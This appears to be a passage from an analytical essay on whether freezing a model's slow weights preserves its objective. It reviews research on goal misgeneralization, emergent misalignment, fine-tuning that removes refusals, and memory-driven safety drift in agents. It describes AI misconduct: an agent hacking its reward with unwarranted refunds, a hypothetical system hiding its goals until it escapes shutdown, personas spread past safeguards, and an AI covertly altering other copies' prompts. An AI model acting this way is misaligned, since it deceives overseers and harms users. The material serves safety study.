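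In training, following the partner and earning rewards always went together, just as doors and redness did in the maze. At test time, the agent received each penalty as an input, so it had the information needed to correct the mistake. But the frozen update rule had never needed to use a penalty to decide whether to trust a partner. Good feedback during deployment therefore doesn't guarantee correction, because the slow weights determine how the system uses it.

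*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that the agent also repeats an incorrect path after the demonstrator has left. Its developers could not tell whether the agent remembered a route through the world or the order of the spheres. They had not set out to produce this kind of failure. In an online discussion, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, someone who appears to be one of the researchers on Shah's team wrote that the case involved "no coaxing at all".

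The same paper has an example in which the mistake arises from the fast state. Shah and colleagues instructed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate an expression once it had the values of all the variables. They also gave it ten worked examples, in each of which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher generally behaved correctly with one or three unknowns, but with none it asked needless questions, such as the value of 6. All ten examples were correct, but they fit "ask about every unknown" and "ask at least one question first" equally well. A learner can therefore pick up the wrong task from its context even when its frozen level is good.

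Running an agent for longer than its training episodes can expose a wrong goal, even if nothing else changes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. A system that learns for months after training on short episodes would face the same risk.

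These agents and Gopher are old systems, so their failures are weak evidence of how often current models learn the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues also designed several of their examples to produce the failure, and they warn that the examples provide little information about how often it occurs. The experiments do show that a correct reward is not enough to ensure that a system learns the intended objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats that conclusion based on an earlier video-game example, without a new test.

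### A freeze protects good and bad objectives alike

The freeze preserves whatever objective training put into the slow weights, whether or not it is the intended one. Poor data, a badly chosen new reward or a malicious update cannot overwrite it later, but neither can training meant to correct a bad objective. A reset restores the same objective even if the fast state has moved away from it.

In another grid world from Shah and colleagues, continued learning corrected a destructive policy. An agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. The chance of a new tree was about 8.7 per cent per step with one tree left, but one in a million with none. As the agent became competent, it cut down nearly all the trees and its reward collapsed. It kept learning, and after a long period of almost no reward it began to harvest sustainably. If developers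 had frozen its weights when the reward first peaked, they would have preserved the policy that destroyed the forest. However, in runs where no tree could grow back on empty land, the agent never recovered.

The repair does not always need a new outer loss. In the video-game example, an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin, but during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When developers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end and typically ignored it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so the agent had probably been hitting the coin by accident. They then trained agents with the same reward but placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and these agents found it wherever it was. A developer could therefore have solved the problem with more varied data and the same outer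 loss, but only by changing the slow weights.

Developers who keep the freeze can still try to correct a bad objective through the fast state, for example with a permanent instruction. The scalar memory that outweighed a frozen contribution shows that this is possible in principle. But making a bad objective easier to override this way may also make a good one easier to override. The correction also disappears at a reset unless developers restore it, and it works only if training has produced an update rule that responds to it. The sphere-collecting agent, for example, kept following its partner despite receiving corrections.

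A simple calculation shows when freezing the slow weights is the better choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the objective is right at the time of the freeze, $c$ the probability that further training would corrupt a right one, and $r$ the probability that it would correct a wrong one. The objective is right later with probability $p$ if developers freeze, and with probability $p(1-c) + (1-p)\,r$ if they keep training. Freezing is better when

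$$p\,c > (1-p)\,r$$

Suppose further training has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting a correct objective, and let $p$ be the probability that the weights already hold the intended one. If $p = 0.9$, freezing is better unless further training would correct a wrong objective more than 90 per cent of the time. If $p = 0.5$, freezing is better only if the chance of correction is below 10 per cent. The calculation treats all wrong objectives as equally harmful and ignores changes in the fast state, which can happen whether or not the weights are frozen.

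Developers would also need to estimate $p$, and good behaviour in training is weak evidence about its value because a pseudo-aligned system behaves well there too. Testing in new situations provides better evidence if the developers can anticipate the differences that matter. Shah and colleagues describe a harder case, hypothetical in their paper, in which a capable system has an unwanted goal and knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. It would behave in training as a well-aligned system would, so passing every test before the freeze would not show which of the two the developers had.

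## Experiments that adapt a model around a frozen base

Even if the frozen weights hold the right objective, learning around them may change what the system does. Researchers have tested this on ordinary language models in two ways. Some keep every original weight fixed and add something small, such as an adapter or a few examples in the prompt. Others freeze only the part of the network that seems responsible for a desired behaviour and train the rest. All the experiments measure the models' answers, so they provide evidence about what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioral objective.

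### Broad misconduct from a small adapter

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, roughly 20 per cent of its answers to questions unrelated to code were misaligned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow fault changes the model's general behaviour.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues added a very small rank-one adapter to a frozen model and trained only the adapter on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as medicine, personal finance or extreme sports. The model then gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects too.

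Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They froze all its original weights and trained either one rank-one adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the network on 6,000 finance questions with risky answers. They then asked each model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Misalignment rose sharply with both kinds of adapter. The rank-one adapter had few parameters, but its output was multiplied by a scaling factor of 256, so it could still have a strong effect.

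The adapted model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to harmful questions stayed largely the same. When Rao and colleagues ran a standard benchmark of harmful requests, they saw no strong sign of the change. Developers who test a learning system only for refusals could therefore miss a broad change in its behavior.

The effect also depends on superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of good advice realigned the model, and that it then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. A quick repair of the fast state may therefore be less durable than it first appears.

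In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 insecure code completions and found that training a small adapter on this data did more damage than training every weight. With low-rank adapters around frozen weights, 3.4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights.

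Their explanation relies on a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. This direction, which they call a persona, exists before the harmful training. An adapter with little capacity can reduce its loss easily by strengthening the persona, whereas training all the weights gives the model enough capacity to learn the narrow coding habit without strengthening the persona. The measurements fit this account, since a rank-one adapter moved the activations slightly towards the persona and full training moved them slightly away. If the account is right, tightly limiting adapter rank could sometimes make learning spread further than developers intended.

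Training on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22 to 24 per cent of the time even when Drake and Eberstadt trained every weight, so a larger capacity to learn does not always prevent misalignment. Their study covers one family of models, and some results come from a single training run.

They also added the persona direction to the activations of a model that shared only its pre-training with the source model. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. The effect is small, but it required no change to the weights. This suggests that the frozen weights can already produce misaligned conduct, and that changing the fast state is enough to elicit it. Petrov and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about prompts.

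### The same effect from context alone

Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmful examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, even though no weights change. They attribute this to a conflict between safety training and the model's tendency to follow its context. The effect grew when they told models to prioritize the context.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading harmful text is enough to make a model give misaligned answers. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of bad advice, either as examples of an assistant's answers or as documents to consult. They then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and repeated the comparison with ten different sets of advice. The rate of misaligned answers was higher when the advice was presented as examples than as documents, by 30.0 percentage points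 for financial advice and 31.6 points for advice on extreme sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 per cent.

Some of the questions were close to finance or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues also analysed 35 that were not. The gap hardly changed. With the financial examples, 28.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, against 1.1 per cent with the documents.

Misalignment depended on whether the model treated the text as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to carry on in the same manner, the model gave misaligned answers to most questions even with the documents. It gave none when the same instruction accompanied harmless advice of matching length, so both the harmful content and the instruction to continue it were necessary.

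The source of the text also mattered for some models. When instructed to continue, Gemini followed bad advice as readily when it was presented as a software tool's output as when it was presented as the assistant's own earlier answers. Grok 4.1 followed bad financial advice in 35.2 per cent of answers when it was presented as its own earlier answers, but in under 2 per cent when it came from a tool. A system that saves both kinds of text to memory without recording their sources would lose a distinction that some models rely on.

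Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap in Grok 4.1 than in Gemini, a weak one in Kimi K2.5, and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. All of these models answer with fixed weights, so freezing cannot explain why the gap differs between them. Differences in training are a likely reason, though developers may also add instructions or filters that outsiders cannot see.

Adding more harmful context did not always increase the effect. In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts, because the model refused more often. Since a frozen network can reject harmful text when given a lot of it, the scalar memory from an earlier section, in which every hostile input pushes the total further down, is a poor model of this behaviour.

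A fixed instruction could also block the effect. Without it, 40 to 56 per cent of Gemini's answers were misaligned in four test conditions. When Liu and colleagues added a system message (a high-priority instruction from the developer) that marked the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each condition was misaligned. They did not test the message against inputs optimised to defeat it. Developers who rely on such a message would have to freeze it along with the slow weights, because a system that edits its own context could remove it.

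### Two tests of freezing what protects refusals

The adapter and prompt experiments froze the whole original network. Other researchers have tried to find the parts of a network that make it refuse harmful requests, and to freeze only those while training the rest. This setup is closer to a multi-timescale learner in which some of the network's layers keep changing.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored individual weights, which they call neurons. If $L$ is the model's loss on refusals of harmful requests, the score of a weight $w$ is

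$$\left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

Researchers scored each weight $w$ in Llama-2-7B-chat by estimating how much the loss would change if $w$ were zero. They froze the highest-scoring weights and fine-tuned the others on ordinary instructions with harmless answers. With 50 or 100 training examples, the model lost most of its refusals even when two thirds of the weights were frozen. With only ten examples, freezing helped preserve refusals, and freezing a larger share of the weights helped more.

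Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, got a much more favourable result by freezing whole layers. They compared how a model processes harmful and harmless questions, and found a range of middle layers where the processing begins to differ. They refined this range by amplifying different sets of layers and counting how many harmless questions the model wrongly refused. In Llama-2-7B-chat, they identified nine adjacent layers out of 32. Freezing these layers during later training preserved most refusals.

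Both teams used Llama-2-7B-chat, so their results can be compared. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after further training. The "reworded" data contained only harmless content, in a form that tends to weaken refusals.

| Experiment | What was frozen | Further training data | Nothing frozen | With the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 29% of weights, scattered | 10 ordinary examples | 53 | 38 |
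| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights, scattered | 10 ordinary examples | 53 | 23 |
| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights, scattered | 100 ordinary examples | 94 | 89 |
| Li and colleagues | 9 adjacent layers | 1,000 ordinary examples | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 9 adjacent layers | 4,000 reworded examples | 58.9 | 6.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Scattered weights, same share as the layers | 4,000 reworded examples | 58.9 | 58.1 |
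| Li and colleagues | 9 adjacent layers | 1,000 ordinary and 50 harmful | 26.0 | 7.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 9 adjacent layers | 1,000 ordinary and 200 harmful | 93.5 | 68.3 |

The size of the frozen share does not explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues froze nine layers, only 28 per cent of the total, and protected refusals better than Wei and colleagues did by freezing 67 per cent of the weights. When Li and colleagues froze the same share of scattered weights, chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, they got almost no benefit.

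The arrangement of the frozen weights seems to matter more. For example, suppose a unit adds two inputs with weights 1 and 0.2 and triggers a refusal when the sum is positive. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 1.2. If developers freeze only the more important weight, training can still lower the other to −1.5, which makes the sum −0.5 and stops the refusal. A high importance score shows that a weight matters now, but changes to other weights may be able to cancel its effect later. When developers freeze a whole layer, it keeps giving the same output for the same input, so training has to change either its input or how later layers use its output. Li and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that the scattered weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety.

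Li and colleagues' result on ordinary data also comes from a much milder test than Wei and colleagues'. With nothing frozen, training on 100 ordinary examples made the model answer 94 per cent of harmful requests in Wei and colleagues' experiment. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 ordinary examples raised the figure to only 10.6 per cent. The teams used different instruction data and training settings, and they counted harmful answers somewhat differently, so the table doesn't show which of these differences caused the gap.

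Mild training cannot fully explain the disagreement, though. The reworded data damaged the unfrozen model about as much as ten examples did in Wei and colleagues' experiment, and freezing adjacent layers still prevented most of that damage. When training was harsh enough to make the unfrozen model answer more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, neither way of freezing worked well. The results therefore differ partly because of which weights were frozen and partly because of how harsh the training was.

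*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that trained the same Llama model on ten examples chosen to weaken its refusals. With nothing frozen, the model answered 99.8 per cent of harmful requests. Freezing the three layers nearest the input reduced this to 79.6 per cent, and freezing six reduced it to 1.15 per cent. Those six layers end just before the block that Li and colleagues identified, which raises doubt about the exact location of the protective layers. When the training data is small, freezing several adjacent layers may be enough, even if a localisation method would choose different ones.

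### More training finds another route

By 2025, freezing was fairly well regarded as a defence. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), for example, describes it as effective at maintaining baseline safety but says it somewhat limits how far a model can adapt. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested freezing more strictly by training on harmful examples and allowing updates to every layer that was not frozen.

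They first damaged a model with harmful training, then looked for the layer at which they could repair it. They ran the damaged and original models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned once they did this at around layer 15 of 32. They then went back to the undamaged model, froze layers 0 to 17, and repeated the harmful training on the remaining layers.

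With 100 harmful examples, the freeze did not preserve refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 to 96 per cent of harmful requests before training and at most 1 per cent afterwards. Results were similar for five other models, each with its own frozen range of layers, including Yi-1.5-9B with 40 of its 48 layers frozen. Replacing the low-rank adapters with ordinary training of the unfrozen weights made no difference.

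Lee and colleagues also tested freezing the blocks that Li and colleagues had identified, on the same four models. Refusals still fell from above 92 per cent to between 0 and 19 per cent, and freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the earlier study's use of ordinary and backdoor data, but that study also used harmful data, as the table shows. Its results had already suggested the same weakness, since the model answered 7.9 per cent of harmful requests after training with 50 harmful examples and 68.3 per cent after training with 200.

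The freeze did help against small amounts of harmful data. Five harmful examples removed nearly all refusals from an unfrozen Llama-3.1-8B, while the version with layers 0 to 17 frozen still refused 91 to 96 per cent of harmful requests. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. When Lee and colleagues mixed harmful examples into a set of 100, the frozen model refused 74 to 92 per cent of requests if 5 of the examples were harmful, but only 8 to 14 per cent if 15 were. This kind of freeze could protect a system from occasional bad data, but not from someone who controls its training data.

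Repeating the repair procedure showed how training bypassed the frozen layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the point at which original activations restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the model, the total change fell to 55 per cent of its unrestricted size, while the average change in each part left unfrozen rose to 157 per cent of its unrestricted size. In four of the six models, training only the last one or two layers reduced refusals to 13 per cent or less.

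Even then, a separate safety classifier rated the frozen models' answers less harmful than those of unfrozen models in all six cases. With 100 harmful examples, it rated 89 to 95 per cent of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe without the freeze and 23 to 63 per cent with it. Many of the other answers repeated the request and commented that it was illegal or unethical, without refusing it. Counting only refusals as safe therefore overstates how much harmful help these models gave, although most answers from the frozen Llama-3.1-8B were still unsafe.

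Some researchers protect activations instead of weights. During fine-tuning, the method in *RefusalGuard* (2026) stabilises the parts of a model's internal representation that support refusals. The paper reports substantially better safety afterwards. This addresses a weakness of freezing weights, because a frozen layer can still receive altered activations.

Protecting a single direction may reduce misalignment with one kind of training data and increase it with another. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while training all its weights on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent in three separate training runs. Steering along random directions did not have this effect. For insecure code, preventing training from moving along the persona direction did reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt think that the persona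 is a shortcut when the data are insecure code, but one part of a wider solution when the data are openly harmful advice.

### How these models differ from a trained multi-timescale learner

In a multi-timescale learner, a frozen update rule determines how strongly new data can change the fast state. In the adapter and freezing experiments, researchers chose the examples, step size and number of passes over the data. Their results show that ordinary training can reach harmful states near a trained model. A learner whose update rule allows only small changes to the fast state might never reach those states, even with the same data.

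*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a multi-timescale learner with a frozen slowest level. Models were adapted to the unaltered prompts they were about to answer. This raised the average share of harmful requests answered at least once in ten tries from 4 to 17 per cent, though the share barely changed for the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

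The position of the faster level may matter too. Tandon and colleagues' model updates feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. When Lee and colleagues left only the last four layers trainable, harmful training removed most refusals in five of six models. The safety classifier rated at least 70 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, but no more than 2 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's. These models' last layers had not been trained for continual updating, nor had their earlier layers been trained to work with last layers that change.

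Training the levels together could make the system either safer or easier to override. With an outer loss that rewards fast learning, the slow weights might let a few examples change behaviour a great deal, while a retention term for the intended behaviour, like the one Irie and colleagues used for old tasks, might make such changes harder. Lee and colleagues mention TAR, an existing method for building safeguards meant to survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but did not include it in their freezing experiments.

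The base models in the freezing experiments had no comparable preparation. Their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests, but finished before anyone chose which layers to freeze or which adapters to add. The layers that were later frozen had not been trained to preserve those refusals while the rest of the network learned.

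## What systems with frozen weights and growing memory show

Today's assistants are a crude version of the proposal. Their weights stay fixed while conversations grow longer, memory features save facts about the user, and agents write notes that other agents later read. This fast state builds up over weeks or months, far longer than any adapter or prompt experiment lasts.

These assistants may keep their objective better or worse than a real multi-timescale learner would. As in the freezing experiments, nobody trained the weights to keep an objective fixed, so a system trained for that purpose might do better. But the assistants' memory is mostly text, which people can read and delete, whereas nobody can read fast weights directly. Text also gives less control over a frozen network than freely chosen vectors do, so fast weights might change a system's behavior more than notes can.

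### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement of 26 August 2025, that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

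The behaviour that training produced degrades even though the weights are fixed. OpenAI's admission of this is credible because the company can see its product's failures and had little to gain from reporting this one. But the statement includes no data on how often the degradation happens, after how many messages, or in which models.

OpenAI's first repair was an update to the default model. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed that the update had reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company also said the updated model was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, harder conversations. If retraining produced these gains, a developer committed to keeping the weights frozen permanently could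 not have made the same repair.

A later update combined more training with a new kind of memory. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which are written by a model trained for the purpose and which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. In tests across several conversations, the gains were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. OpenAI ran these tests internally and did not publish the starting rates. If the percentages are relative, a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. Still, the summaries show that fast state can support trained behaviour as well as erode it, since an assistant with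 no memory between chats would miss a danger that becomes clear only across several of them.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, outside researchers Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model labelled the messages and agreed with human readers about as closely as they agreed with each other. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations.

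Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards in these areas may weaken over many turns, but they also say that the topics themselves may keep people talking. Their sample can't show which explanation is right. Participants came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so the percentages describe bad cases rather than ordinary use.

*DelusionEval* (2026) turned logs from 18 such users into a test for newer models. It gives a model one of 589 real conversation histories and checks the reply for behaviour linked to delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed this behaviour, but each was continuing a conversation that another chatbot had helped shape, and it might never have reached that point by itself.

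### Agents that learn from their own record

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that accumulated memory changes an agent's behavior. The researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 real software problems in three rounds, distilling strategies from its attempts while its weights stayed fixed. They then gave the agent 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the accumulated memory in its context.

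In another experiment, they wrote the memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had three past successes, three past failures and a new request, and they tested seven leading models on them. In one medical case, the memory favoured reassurance, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The table gives the results as percentages, including those from a test in which they prompted the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently.

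| Measure | No memory | With memory | Memory marked as reference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: malicious requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Coding agent: successful attacks | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Hand-written cases: unsafe answers, average | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |

These effects are large, but the coding agent's prompt changed along with its memory. The prompt without memory described the agent only as a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with memory added an instruction to learn from successful engineering tasks and use those strategies to complete the current one. Shao and colleagues report no control with neutral text of the same length, so some of the drop in refusals may come from that instruction or from the longer prompt. The drop also overstates the harm, since a quarter of the answers with memory were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

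In the hand-written cases, the prompt supplied part of the objective. The customer-service agent read that an interaction was "successful" if the customer's satisfaction score reached 90, and it saw how often each action had achieved this. Shao and colleagues call the result deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent exploits whatever earned good scores before, against the interests of the user or the business. It could equally be called obedience to a badly chosen metric. The frozen weights did not make the models disregard that metric, but they did affect how far each model went. GPT-5 consistently gave the fewest unsafe answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most.

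Memory can also change conduct abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, this time letting the agent build its own memory, and tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. The size of the change is uncertain because each test used only ten queries. It is also unclear what feedback the agent received, because the evaluator prompt in the appendix rewards a salesman for lying about a drone, which doesn't fit a refund scenario.

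If the account is right, though, weak writes protected the scalar memory in a way that they don't protect such an agent. A text memory has no obvious step size, and one note about a refund can outweigh fifty rounds of ordinary service.

A system with fixed weights can come to behave worse even without any memory of past tasks. Shao and colleagues used a search procedure to improve a coding agent's workflow, the sequence of calls it makes to the model. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them, and refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Probability could account for most of this drop. If three independent attempts each refuse 36.3 per cent of the time, and the system refuses only when all three do, it refuses 4.8 per cent of the time. In that case, changing the rule for choosing among the model's answers would be enough to lower the refusal rate,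 without any change in the model's dispositions.

One comparison in the same paper supports freezing the weights. When models trained themselves by updating their own weights, they gradually became less safe, and a round of extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting rate. With frozen weights, resetting the memory is enough to undo such a decline.

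### Separating memory from a changing workload

Counting an agent's mistakes over several months would not show whether its memory caused them. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Remembering More, Risking More* with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, covering the months in which the company approached collapse. Assistants with and without memory both made more and more unsafe disclosures and commitments as they worked through the emails, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

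Researchers saved copies of the agents' memory at different stages and gave each copy the same probes, without letting the probes alter it. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer was unsafe, the same model without memory answered safely, and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory. Across eight memory designs, agents with memory committed more violations than the no-memory baseline, and violations tended to rise as harmless records accumulated. The content of the records mattered more than their order, since shuffling them made little difference.

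This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but in office assistants it mostly shows misuse of information. For example, an assistant reveals one patient's details to another, or uses an old postcode after a correction. In one case, a memory system merged two severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the assistant promised a third employee £20,000. These failures could all happen without a change in the assistant's objective. In addition, the main set of probes consisted of requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary users would see such failures.

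The study's results for tool-using agents come closer to showing a change in conduct. These agents have lasting access to a user's files and credentials, including fake credentials that the researchers planted and the agents should never reveal. Violations again rose as the agents accumulated memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think that safety instructions lose influence as the surrounding text grows, and that routine notes about configurations make handling credentials seem normal. If so, a frozen safeguard can lose its effect even though its wording stays the same, because it makes up a smaller share of the context.

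*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) adds the control that the coding experiment lacked. It compares the calls an agent makes to outside software when it has no memories, neutral memories or biased memories, and counts only the deterioration beyond what neutral memories cause. Biased memories worsened the calls in every model tested, even when they were a small fraction of what the agent retrieved, so the presence of memory alone cannot explain the whole effect.

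### Personas that users carry from chat to chat

Closing a conversation resets an ordinary chatbot, but some users undo the reset. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who believed they had "awakened" a character in their chatbot, often one preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own awareness. They then posted on its behalf, sometimes with the AI writing nearly everything. Users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to call up such a character in a new chat, and "spores", longer files that preserve a particular one. Some moved their character to a different company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

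These are case reports. Lopez searched hundreds of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, for a pattern among people who had chosen to post. The evidence includes few full transcripts and no count of users who tried the same prompts without result. In an informal test of a few seeds on a newer ChatGPT model, Lopez found that about half produced a character of the right kind. One of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues collected gives some independent support. In it, a user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then revised the message and pasted it into several conversations.

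The causes are harder to establish. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, nearly all involving GPT-4o. Users credited a memory feature that OpenAI released on 10 April, after the surge had begun. Lopez thinks a model update on 27 March is the more likely cause. A commenter objected that the comparison with parasites leaves out what the users believe, since someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble might spread its messages out of ordinary altruism.

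For the freeze proposal, where the state is stored matters more than who drives the process. Even if a developer resets every memory it controls, a user can paste the saved text back in. Some personas also survived a move to another company's model, so the text evidently contains much of what defines them. The weights also seem to affect how easily a persona begins, since most of the cases began with GPT-4o and other models mainly continued existing ones.

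### Three routes by which values could change

Most of these observations are about how systems behaved, and none shows that a system acquired lasting new values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a LessWrong sequence on continual learning in language-model agents, describes three ways a system could acquire them.

One way an agent can learn bad behaviour is through the incentives of deployment. Before release, a company can choose training tasks that do not reward such behaviour. An agent that learns on the job is in effect still being trained, with the objective of doing well at whatever job it has. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Freezing the slowest level keeps these lessons out of the slow weights, but the faster levels can still learn them. The refund-giving agent is a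 small example of this in text memory.

Another route is for the agent to save its own reflections. An agent told to be helpful, harmless and honest will find that these aims sometimes conflict, and might resolve this by ranking one above the others. It might also conclude that its values are special cases of one simpler principle, as a utilitarian reduces common moral rules to maximising welfare. With persistent memory, it can start the next conversation from these conclusions.

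Freezing the weights leaves this route open. Deleting a saved conclusion would work only until the agent meets the same conflict and reaches it again by reasoning. The post's argument here is speculative. The post reports no case in which saved reflection changed a deployed system's values, and it acknowledges that several researchers disagree about what would trigger such a change.

Values could also spread between instances through shared memory. A chatbot that "wants" to influence other copies still generally needs a person to pass its text along, as in Lopez's cases, but coding agents that share a notes file already have a direct channel. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on.

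Freezing the weights does not close this channel and may help a harmful note spread, since text that sways one copy will probably sway others with identical weights. Resetting a single copy doesn't help if it reads the same note again from the shared store. According to the post, all three routes become more dangerous when memory is unreadable and updates have no limit. But readable text has its own drawback, because an agent can copy a file of notes far more easily than it can copy weights.

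### What developers' risk reports cover

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined whether developers consider this kind of spread. Of the reports it compared, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 contained no substantive analysis of losing control of the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave more relevant evidence, including on monitoring, and Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control, but neither discussed spread. The survey covers only what these five documents contain, so a developer may have studied the problem without publishing the work.

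Redwood worries that tests before release can miss a goal that appears only in rare, real situations and then spreads to other copies through shared context. It considers this quite unlikely with current models but still the most plausible near-term way for a deployed AI to become consistently hostile. It cites the period when Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which it attributes to a trait spreading through online posts. Redwood provides no measurements that would distinguish this from other causes.

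It also describes how an AI with access to its developer's servers could, without changing the weights file, alter the prompts and memory files of other copies or add a vector to the model's activations as it runs. Comparing the frozen weights with the audited version would not detect any of these changes.

Even Anthropic's report, in Redwood's view, did not fully account for the issue in its overall risk assessment. The report's main reassurance was that Mythos cannot plan and act in secret well enough to spread misalignment unnoticed. Redwood largely agrees, but expects that more capable models will soon be able to. A permanent freeze would make the reassurance last longer, because it rules out more capable slow weights. The developer would then have to track what planning skills the faster levels had picked up since release.

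## What a frozen level makes auditable and what it does not

An auditor who examined the slow weights before release can easily check months later whether the findings about them still hold, by comparing the frozen weights with the audited copy. Everything that has changed is in the fast state, which the auditor can save, remove or recompute. Predicting how that state will affect what the system does next is much harder, and research on it is at an early stage.

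### Checks that a freeze makes possible

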